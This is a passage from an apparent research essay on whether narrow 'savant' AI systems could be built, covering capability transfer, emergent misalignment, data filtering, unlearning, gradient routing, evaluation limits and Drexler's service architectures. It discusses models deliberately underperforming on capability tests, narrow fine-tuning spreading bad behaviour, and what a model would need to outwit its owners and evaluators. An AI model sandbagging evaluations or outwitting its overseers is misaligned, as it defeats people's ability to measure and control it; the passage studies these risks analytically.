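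Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores would rise together even if developers had improved each ability separately. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. That is a large drop, but most of the pattern remained.

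Researchers also disagree about whether one factor is enough to explain models' scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks and identified three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the leading component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The drop might mean abilities are starting to separate, but the 64 per cent figure comes from just four models.

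Even a very strong general factor wouldn't show that skill in one field causes skill in another. Schools with more money may have better orchestras and better football teams, even though playing the violin doesn't make anyone better at football. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines all the scores, so improving it raises them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

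Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. In its data, a general component accounts for about half the variation, and a second, weaker component separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models that score highly on the second component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at coding and other practical tasks, and Claude did not also become exceptional at mathematics. The evidence is tentative because the second component is only borderline significant.

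These samples also leave out the narrow machines that the proposal is about. A chess engine can't take a reading test, so it never appears in the data, and a sample of broadly trained language models can't show whether a narrow machine will develop broader skills. Zhu's 12 benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, finding information in long documents, following instructions and office work, but none of them measures persuasion or deception.

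### Training on one subject

Training a model on one subject and testing it on others can show whether the link between skills is deep or contingent. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics. They first tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over much more reliably than models trained to copy worked solutions.

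They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same mathematics problems. One version learned to copy solutions written by a larger model. The other attempted the problems itself and received a reward when its final answer was right. The table gives the average score on four tests in each group.

| Tests | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
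|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and spotting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

With reinforcement learning, the model improved at subjects it had not practised, though some of the gain may be less impressive than it looks. The planning score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, but it rose further when the model copied solutions instead, so the original model may have scored low partly because it didn't answer in the expected form. Without the planning test, the second group's average still rose from 36.6 to 46.2. In the third group, most of the gain came from one conversation test, and the other three tests rose by about four points on average.

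The model that copied solutions became narrower in one respect, because its average on the third group of tests fell by more than half. But this damage was accidental, and the model also got better at planning, an ability that outwitting people seems to require.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen and a second model, Google's Gemma. Both were trained on the same 48,000 problems and improved at mathematics, but on many tests outside mathematics and coding, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Whether skill spreads to other fields therefore depends on the model as well as the subject.

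Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training mostly changed how often the model used approaches it already had. If so, mathematics practice helps with another subject when the approaches it strengthens also work there, and does harm when that subject needs an approach the practice has suppressed. About one in eight answers after training used an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers, but the original model might have used it too if they had collected more answers.

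Other experiments show that skill spreads unevenly between fields. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a smaller Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it had practised, but it improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it had practised those. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained a model to run computer code while solving mathematics problems and found similar benefits in physics, business, philosophy and biology. The model seems to have learned when to use a tool, which is the kind of general method the argument depends on.

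The argument's second step requires mathematics to improve a machine's understanding of people, and the evidence for that is weaker. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not, using tests of theory of mind. The reasoning models generally did no better, and they tended to do worse the longer they reasoned. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning models answer such questions more robustly, but suggests they do so without any new way of reasoning about people. It also finds that models in general are much better at these tasks than two years earlier.

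There is some evidence that skill also transfers in the other direction, from social tasks to mathematics. *MARO* (2026) trained models through social games, and their scores on mathematics and following instructions typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. So dealing with people and doing mathematics may share some methods, at least in these models.

All of these models had been pretrained on a wide range of text before the experiments began. When mathematics training improved a model's answers about biology, the biology itself came from pretraining. The experiments therefore show that training on one subject can make a general system better at others, so giving a language model only mathematics to practise may not produce a savant. They don't show that a machine trained only on mathematics from the start would learn anything about people.

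A model's behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the bad behaviour is broad but uneven. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training questions and for unrelated ones, which may help explain why the effect spreads.

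Such training makes a model more likely to give harmful advice, but this is not a spread of ability, because the model could probably have written the same advice before. The result matters for building a savant because it shows that narrow training of a general system can have broad effects. Bad conduct could not spread to other fields in a machine that had no ability in them.

### Machines that stayed narrow

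Chess engines are the longest-running evidence against the argument that skill in one field brings skill in others. They overtook the best human players in the 1990s and have become far stronger since, but they still only play chess. Protein-structure predictors and weather models have also far exceeded what an unaided person can do, yet they cannot hold a conversation or understand what their users want.

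| System | What it learns from | What it produces | Known gains outside its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chess games and positions | A move | None |
| Protein-structure predictor | Protein sequences and measured structures | Positions of atoms | None |
| Weather model | Records of past weather | A forecast | None |
| Language model after mathematics practice | Text on nearly every subject, then mathematics problems | Text | Some, mostly in other reasoning |

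These systems show that the third step is false as a general rule. Developers have made some machines very capable in one field without giving them any means of outwitting people elsewhere. The first step may still be true of them. A weather model may work better if it represents how storms form than if it memorises old maps. But a machine won't apply its method for representing storms to a guard unless it has information about guards and a reason to use it.

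The narrow systems differ from the language model in both their data and their task. Protein data contains nothing about what people believe, and a protein-structure predictor gets no reward for knowing it. Because these systems' data and tasks are both narrow, they can't show which one keeps the systems narrow. The mathematics experiments suggest that the data matters more, since models improved at other subjects even when they practised only mathematical problems. The Diplomacy program that did badly with human allies also fits this explanation, since it had learned only by playing against itself.

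### A superhuman mathematician or engineer

Whether a superhuman AI mathematician could also outwit people would depend on how its developers built it. They could train it from scratch on proofs in a formal language, which a computer can check line by line. Such a machine would resemble a chess engine, because its whole environment would consist of symbols and rules. It might discover theorems about probability and bargaining that apply to people, but it would have no facts about anyone in particular. If an owner later gave it such facts, it might quickly put them to use.

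Developers could instead train a language model in mathematics. This is the easier way to build a mathematical system that can read a question in English and explain its answer. But the system would have learned a great deal about people before that training began, and the training might also make it better at planning. It would therefore not be a savant, even if its owners used it only for mathematics.

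A machine that does engineering is harder to keep narrow because much of engineering involves dealing with people. One that adjusts the shape of a wing to reduce drag in a simulator is narrow, like the protein-structure predictor. One whose job is to get the aircraft into service has to deal with suppliers who deliver late, inspectors who doubt its calculations and a finance director who wants to cancel the project. Its goals have many stages, and people are part of its environment. The theorem suggests that a capable agent in roughly these circumstances will need a model of those people, though a real company doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions.

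Optimizing the second machine further would make its model of people more useful to it. Once it could design a wing in a minute, a better design method would save almost no time, while winning over the inspector might save a year. The argument from spreading competence is most convincing for machines like this one, whose success depends on how people respond to them. These include any engineering machine whose score rises when somebody approves its work.

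Even then, skill with people might come slowly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes expertise as mental representations specific to a field, developed through practice and feedback. He reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which experienced weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians are among those who perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and people who select staff are among those who perform badly. Forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon find out whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years to learn the result of a decision, and never learns what would have happened after a different one.

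This suggests that a general method for learning will work less well on people than on the weather. But a machine could get much more feedback than a parole officer does. If it held a million conversations a day and recorded which ones ended in agreement, learning to persuade would become more like learning to forecast the weather. The engineer would be much safer if it could practise on only a handful of inspectors.

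### Human savants

Human savants seem to show that great skill can exist without general ability. According to *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, their skills usually fall into five areas: art, music, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date). These skills come with an exceptional memory for detail, but without understanding.

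The skill can involve more than memory, however. According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language*, some savants work out the rules of the calendar after seeing only a few calendars. They can then name the weekday of 31 July 1914 or list the years in which March begins on a Friday. Finding general rules in this narrow field did not by itself make them good at everything else, which is modest evidence against the idea that general methods learned in one field must carry over to others.

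Special ability in one field does not reliably go with poor social ability. About half of savants are autistic, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, and autism often involves difficulty with social communication. But among autistic people, those with special abilities tend to have fewer autistic traits, or better social skills, than those without. The reverse holds in the general population, where children with special abilities show more autistic traits than other children. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a machine with a special ability must be socially unskilled.

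It is also unclear how unusual savants are. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* estimates that about 1 in 3 autistic people have savant or exceptional abilities, and rejects the popular figure of 1 in 200. The estimate depends on how exceptional a skill has to be and on whether researchers think to look for it. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* compared autistic savants with other autistic people and with people who had neither condition, and taught all three groups calendar calculation. It concluded that the savants had a distinct psychological profile, so autism alone does not explain their skills.

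In most people, unlike savants, scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor accounting for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. At a correlation of 0.5, one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, so many people can still do well on one test and poorly on another.

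Psychologists don't agree on why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* sets out several explanations. Spearman proposed a single cause, a kind of "mental energy". Others think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes, or that abilities help each other grow during childhood. Only the last explanation implies that skill in one field brings skill in another. If Spearman was right, a person good at algebra will probably be good with words too, but practising algebra won't improve their vocabulary.

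Studies of people, including savants, can't settle whether machines skilled in one field will be skilled in others. Everyone who takes a mental test has a human brain and grew up among other people. Even a savant with a severe disability has spent years with parents and teachers, so no human being is as ignorant of people as a chess engine, whose developers gave it only chess. Savant skills also lie in fields such as music and calendar calculation, where great ability doesn't require managing a laboratory or getting an aircraft past its inspectors. A savant's ability to name the day of the week for any date in history is therefore weak evidence about a machine that has to do those jobs better than anyone alive.

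## Building narrow systems and testing that they are narrow

The builders of a savant could train it only on data from its own field, as builders of chess engines do. They could also filter unwanted subjects out of a broad body of data, or train a general system and then remove the skills it shouldn't have. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on small models and mostly to remove dangerous facts.

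### Training on narrow data

Narrow training works for chess, proteins and weather, but developers seldom use it for tasks that involve language. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Most models for a single field are fine-tuned general models.

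This may be a matter of convenience, since one general model can do many jobs. But some skills might also be very hard to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues devised a toy task to show how that could happen. They used small neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts.

Each network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros. In an easy task, it has to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. Each of the four easy tasks has its own four positions, and a few extra digits indicate which task to do. In the hard task, the network has to determine whether the number of ones across all sixteen positions is odd or even.

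Finding only some of the positions doesn't help in the hard task. A network that has found fifteen of the sixteen is still right only half the time, because the digit it ignores changes the answer whenever that digit is a one. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. But a network that can already do the easy tasks only has to combine their answers. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones, three of the groups are odd, so the total is odd.

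Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on examples of all five tasks. Of these, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of another 40 networks, trained on the hard task alone, learned it within two billion. Of 40 networks with one fewer layer, 19 learned the hard task, and they learned it much more slowly. This fits the explanation that a network works out the easy answers in one layer and combines them in the next.

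Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Even the "broad" training in their experiment was very narrow, because all five tasks were about counting ones. So the result means that a machine may need to learn geometry and mechanics before it can design a wing, but its developers could teach it those subjects without teaching it about people.

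Keeping a system narrow becomes difficult when the easier skills it must learn include language. A machine that reads specifications in English, instead of only drawings and numbers, has to learn from English text, most of which is about people or written for them.

Michaud and colleagues also ask whether a general model's abilities are a large collection of separate skills or come from a single general method. No experiment has settled this. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to copy the ones they want into a small, specialised model. If they come from a single method, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be much harder to build.

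### Filtering broad data

Filtering the training data tries to remove a language model's knowledge of one subject while keeping most of its breadth. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology with some bearing on weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program searched every document for keywords from a list. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of them, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, for part of the training data, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Running both programs took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

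To avoid handling dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on related but harmless questions. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two question formats, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood this, whereas earlier safeguards that developers had added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run many more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless dataset and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

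Discarding whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject from training data. If an article about growing vegetables in water contains one remark about salmonella, the developer must either lose the article or keep the remark. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them.

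The stricter version worked better. Its largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The largest filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They lost only a little of their ability in biology.

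Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models could also still identify medicine as a subject they hadn't learned. After the same training in refusing medical questions, the model trained with hidden words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow system to refuse questions outside its field, although the model wasn't very good at distinguishing branches of medicine.

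Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few passages the filter misses. Their largest model and O'Brien and colleagues' were both small compared with the models that leading companies sell.

A strict filter also throws away useful text. One classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built could catch 98 per cent of its target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing power, a model learns best from unfiltered data. Its experiments tested filtering for quality, not danger, so they don't show that removing medicine or weapons biology must harm a model's other skills. But they do suggest that developers who filter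 heavily may be giving up some performance, which would put them at a disadvantage against competitors.

For a savant, the most important limit of filtering is that the filtered model can still use new information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a machine trained on no text about its owner can still learn about her from an email. Drexler's knowledge metering therefore has to control everything the machine receives.

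### Filtering out an understanding of people

Weapons biology is a small subject that specialists write about in a recognisable vocabulary, but information about how people think and behave appears in many kinds of writing. A filter that removed it would have to discard novels, letters, news, reviews and advertisements, because all of them record what somebody believed, wanted or did. It might also have to discard much technical writing, since even a physics textbook that warns students against a common mistake contains information about how people think.

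No one seems to have published an experiment that filtered this understanding out of a language model's training data or tried to make a model unlearn it. Three kinds of related evidence give some idea of what would happen.

A model can learn something about a subject from very little text. Rathi and Radford recount that the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted short French phrases. Users could still get some basic French out of it. The remarks about people scattered through manuals and textbooks might likewise teach a model something about people, though understanding people is presumably harder than learning basic French.

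Filtering may also work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers had filtered abusive text out of training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a filter can remove a scientific fact because it is precise and appears in only a few documents. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, and a model may even need to have seen rudeness in order to avoid it. They don't discuss understanding people, which is an ability rather than a tendency. But like a tendency, it comes from documents of every kind, so filtering will probably work less well on it than on weapons biology.

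The third kind of evidence, from inside the models, suggests that removing a language model's ability to represent other people's mental states (theory of mind) may also harm its grasp of language. *CoSToM* (2026) finds that models represent these states mainly in their early layers, which developers might therefore target. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identified a very small set of parameters that affects theory of mind, but disturbing them also harmed the models' understanding of language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that theory of mind and the ability to grasp what a speaker means work together in these models.

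Following instructions and manipulating people may both depend on understanding what people want. Someone who says "it's cold in here" beside an open window is usually asking for it to be closed, and a listener has to work that out. Similarly, an owner who tells a machine that designs aircraft that a wing "looks a bit heavy" expects a lighter wing. A model that had lost its understanding of people might therefore be bad at following instructions as well as at manipulation. These studies disturbed or examined models in small ways and did not try to remove the whole ability, so they show that removing it would harm other useful abilities, but not that removing it is impossible.

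Developers could still filter the training data to remove particular facts that a machine would need to outwit its owners. Rathi and Radford expect that their method would also work on text about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, though they have not tested this. A model that had never read such text would know less about its own situation, and that knowledge is one of the five things it seems to need to outwit people. However, the model would still know how to flatter and bargain.

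### Removing skills during or after training

Most developers already have a general model and would rather remove a skill from it than train a new model from scratch. Unlearning methods try to do this, but researchers had found before 2025 that they often fail. A common method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains a model so that text on the forbidden subject produces nearly random activity inside the network, while other text produces the same activity as before.

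A model treated with RMU looks extremely ignorant until somebody retrains it. Rathi and Radford found that such a model at first had much larger errors on medical text than their filtered models did, but its errors fell steeply almost as soon as they retrained it on medical articles. At their largest model size, the model trained with hidden words needed 13 times as many retraining tokens as the RMU model to match an unfiltered model.

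The usual explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from work published in 2023, is that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying abilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" that stops the model from using them, and a little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. Even retraining on harmless text can do this. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked knowledge of weapons biology.

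Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to act as if it lacks some knowledge may not remove that knowledge, even in ideal conditions. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen it, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored the knowledge. Two models can therefore answer alike even though one needs much less training to acquire a forbidden skill.

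Their remedy was to train a new network by distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher had unlearned a skill and the student started with random parameters, the student picked up the wanted abilities but not the unwanted one. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the old model's parameters with random noise and then repairing it by distillation. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this work used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining.

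Training a savant by distillation would require a teacher whose answers show no understanding of people. A teacher that writes considerate explanations for its users would pass some of that understanding on to the student. A student that learned only from the teacher's drawings and calculations would know much less about people, but it would also be unable to explain itself.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that prepares for the removal of unwanted knowledge. Training normally adjusts parameters throughout the network after each batch of examples. With gradient routing, developers choose one part of the network before training, and examples on the unwanted subject can adjust only that part. After training, they delete that part.

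Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved gradient routing and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of retraining to match an ordinary model in biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was. Gradient routing also slowed the learning of everything else by about 6 per cent.

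Gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on simple stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish when some of the Spanish stories were unlabelled. Filtering soon failed, because the model could learn Spanish from even a few stories left in the data. With gradient routing, the unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the part of the network that was already handling Spanish, so deleting that part also removed much of what the model had learned from them, though it left the model's English slightly worse.

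Gradient routing may work less well for removing an understanding of people than for separating Spanish from English, even though it can tolerate missing labels and nobody could label all the text that teaches a model about people. The two languages are easy to tell apart, and a story can be written in one without the other. If nearly every document teaches a model something about people, gradient routing would either send most of the data to the part that developers will delete or leave much of the unwanted ability in the rest.

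Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, has the same problem, because skills can share parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of their odd-or-even tasks, then tried to remove one while keeping the other. The two often overlapped, so after heavy pruning and a little retraining, a network could still do some of the tasks they had tried to remove. When they first trained the network with a penalty on the number of parts it used, they could prune it without recovering any of the unwanted family.

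Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to make a smaller one for the programming language Python. Pruning followed by retraining took less data than distillation or training a small model from scratch. However, removing parts at random eventually worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. If the model had kept its Python skill in separate parts, random cuts should have done more damage. They did not test what else the pruned models could do, so it is unknown whether the models were narrower as well as smaller.

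Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data and set aside some of the most medical ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the documents they had set aside, which made the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed more than 20 times as much retraining as one trained with filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, from 3 in the smallest model. General performance hardly suffered, though the model got somewhat worse at biology.

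Although the multiple is large, the amount of text is small. The model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model does. Its original training had used about 20 billion tokens, so by this measure a determined person could undo the suppression with about one ten-thousandth as much text. Its answers to medical exam questions recovered more slowly.

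| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Removed | Kept | How long it lasted under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered documents | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | General knowledge | Still resisted after about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, filtered tokens | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Most biology, other subjects | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU |
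| Shilov and colleagues, gradient routing | 254 million | Biology | The rest of Wikipedia | 92 million tokens, against 13 million after RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | Most biology, other subjects | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.15 million after RMU |

The figures in the last column can't be compared between rows because the experiments used different subjects, data and model sizes. After simple filtering, recovery took at least 85 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, but about 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. The experiments also defined recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues judged it by answers to questions, and the others by how well a model predicted text. Within each experiment, though, it took longer to teach a model knowledge it had never acquired than to restore knowledge that somebody had tried to remove afterwards.

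### Proving that an ability is absent

Suppose a developer claims that a model can't manipulate people, and an evaluator tests this. If the model manipulates a volunteer in a fair test, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learned much less, because the test may have been too weak, the evaluator may have prompted the model in the wrong way, or the model may have been holding back.

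Quiz scores can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, and added a format in which a model had to judge each answer separately. Some of their attempts to draw out hidden knowledge raised the filtered models' scores on multiple choice but not on the other format, so they suspect that the models had only become better at guessing. Scores also often rose when they taught models deliberately false biology, which shows that the test was measuring something besides knowledge.

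A good way to check a test is to give it to a model known to have the ability being tested. O'Brien and colleagues could do this because they had also trained an unfiltered model on the same amount of text. It scored well above the filtered models, so the questions could detect the knowledge when it was there. An evaluator of a large commercial model will rarely have a matching model to compare, since training one could cost nearly as much as the original. No pair of filtered and unfiltered models exists for an understanding of people, because nobody seems to have built the filtered one.

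Repeated failure also leaves room for rare success. If a model has a chance $p$ of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An evaluator who has seen a model fail to deceive anyone in 300 attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time. If 10,000 people talk to it, up to about 100 of them could be deceived. The calculation also assumes that those people resemble the test volunteers and ask similar things. A better prompt, a longer conversation or a new source of information could change the success rate completely.

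O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with supplied passages shows how large such a change can be. Their filtered models failed when they had to rely on memory but did well when the passage contained the answer. The two tests measured different abilities. An evaluator who tests a savant without documents, search tools or access to email learns little about what it can do for an owner who provides them.

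A model that deliberately underperforms on the test is a harder problem. A true savant could not do this, because it wouldn't know that anyone was testing it. But the evaluator can't assume the model is a true savant, because that is what the test is supposed to establish.

Retraining partly avoids this problem because it goes beyond prompting the model to do its best. If a few examples are enough to restore an ability, the model probably had it all along. O'Brien and colleagues note that several earlier researchers had argued that a model which resists many kinds of retraining very likely lacks the ability. Their own models resisted retraining for longer than any others they knew of, so those models would be among the best candidates for lacking the ability.

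However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that slow relearning is poor evidence that knowledge is absent. They argue mathematically that how much a model knows and how fast it learns are separate properties. Two versions of a model can give the same answer to every question and still learn at different speeds. They also construct an example that contains no information about the right answers but learns them in a single step.

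Rosati and colleagues then retested O'Brien and colleagues' models. The original filtered model reached 58.5 per cent on the questions used for retraining, while the unfiltered one reached 68.9 per cent. After they changed the filtered model in a way that did not affect its answers, it reached 69.3 per cent. A similar change in the other direction made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one had.

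Rosati and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that filtering may give little or no protection against retraining. They ran each test three times, for 293 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000. On questions the models had not practised, the unfiltered model still led, though its lead shrank from about 15 points to 6. Nothing in the result suggests that the filtered model had learned the biology before retraining. But the experiment does undermine retraining as a test of what a model has already learned. An unfiltered model that has learned the subject can look slow to recover, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned it.

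O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and that other attacks would probably get more out of their models. The same caution applies to any evaluator working in 2025 or 2026. An evaluator can show that a model has an ability, that it has less of that ability than another model under the same test, or that a stated amount of effort failed to bring the ability out. None of this shows that the ability will stay absent with different prompts, new tools or further training, and results from models of a few billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

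The evidence of narrowness is better for a system trained only on narrow data from the start, because an evaluator can inspect both its training data and the kinds of output it can produce. For example, an evaluator can tell without testing any conversations that a protein-structure predictor won't flatter anyone, because it outputs only protein structures. The evaluator still has to check that the training data doesn't reveal more than it seems to, but that data is a known collection of files that people can list and search. There is no comparable list of what a language model trained on very broad data might have learned.

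## Combining narrow systems

A protein-structure predictor could pass every check for narrowness and still become part of a larger machine. If its owners connect it to a hundred other narrow systems, the combined system may be able to do things that none of its parts can, including outwitting people. A rule that limits each machine separately would not prevent this, because each machine would still be narrow.

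Human intelligence may itself be a combination of narrow systems, if Tooby is right that the mind is a bundle of "idiot savants". Adding different programs widens the range of problems the bundle can handle, though there will always be some it can't. He suggested that engineers do the same with specialised programs by networking them into collectives.

He also explained why connecting the programs is not enough. Something has to determine which program or combination of programs will help with a given problem. Programs that store information in different ways need a common format. The system also needs rules for which program takes over when two conflict. Tooby faced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his fear of falling clashed with his need to reach safety.

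Natural selection solved these problems by testing the mind's specialized programs together over an enormous number of lives. The human mind is therefore evidence that a collection of specialized programs can be general, but much weaker evidence that programs built separately will become general once they are connected.

In the same 2015 report that proposed teaching a compressed learner a single field, Drexler acknowledged that engineers could build risky systems out of safe components, and that such a system might have "effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". A narrow specialist usually solves only part of a problem, so engineers will naturally combine several, as firms combine human specialists.

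### Services instead of an agent

Four years later, Drexler (2019) gave a fuller reply in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each perform tasks on request. Some translate text or design aircraft, some coordinate other services, and some develop a new service when none exists for the job. Drexler claims that the collection could do everything a general system can without acting as a single agent. He doesn't claim that it would be narrow, and writes that "comprehensive" here means effectively the same as "general" in AGI.

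The argument depends first on tasks being bounded. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives. Acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown would not improve the translation, and developers who penalise wasted computation will tend to remove any tendency to do either. Drexler thinks coordination is bounded too, since finding out what a user wants, choosing a service and checking the result are all tasks that end.

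The design also includes fixed interfaces between programs. In Drexler's 2015 scheme, the program that takes the engineer's instructions passes a physical description to programs that generate designs and others that test them in simulation. These programs exchange only technical descriptions, so they don't need to handle anything else the engineer says, such as remarks about her boss.

The services also share no long-range goal. Some even work against each other, with one proposing an answer and another looking for faults in it. A user who distrusts one service can consult a competing one, which she couldn't do if they were all a single agent.

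This reply loses some of the appeal of savants, because Drexler accepts that a good translator needs to know about history, sport and human motives. Many of his services would therefore not be savants, and their safety depends on their tasks staying bounded. He makes a good case that a general collection of services need not outwit anyone. But he also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that people could combine services into a single general agent, and that risky agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it.

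The simplest arrangement, which Bundy calls a "Big Switch", sends each task to the appropriate narrow system. He reports that researchers generally consider it inadequate because it doesn't combine several mental processes, as people routinely do. Suppose a farmer asks whether to sell her wheat before a storm. A switch can send the question to a weather model or to a price model, but the answer depends on both.

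If a switch between narrow systems can't combine weather with prices, it can't plan across fields either, and outwitting people usually requires such planning. This limit makes the switch safe but also less useful. Drexler's coordinating services would combine knowledge from different fields, which would make the collection of systems more useful but also give it one of the abilities it needs to outwit people.

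### Three specialists and a person

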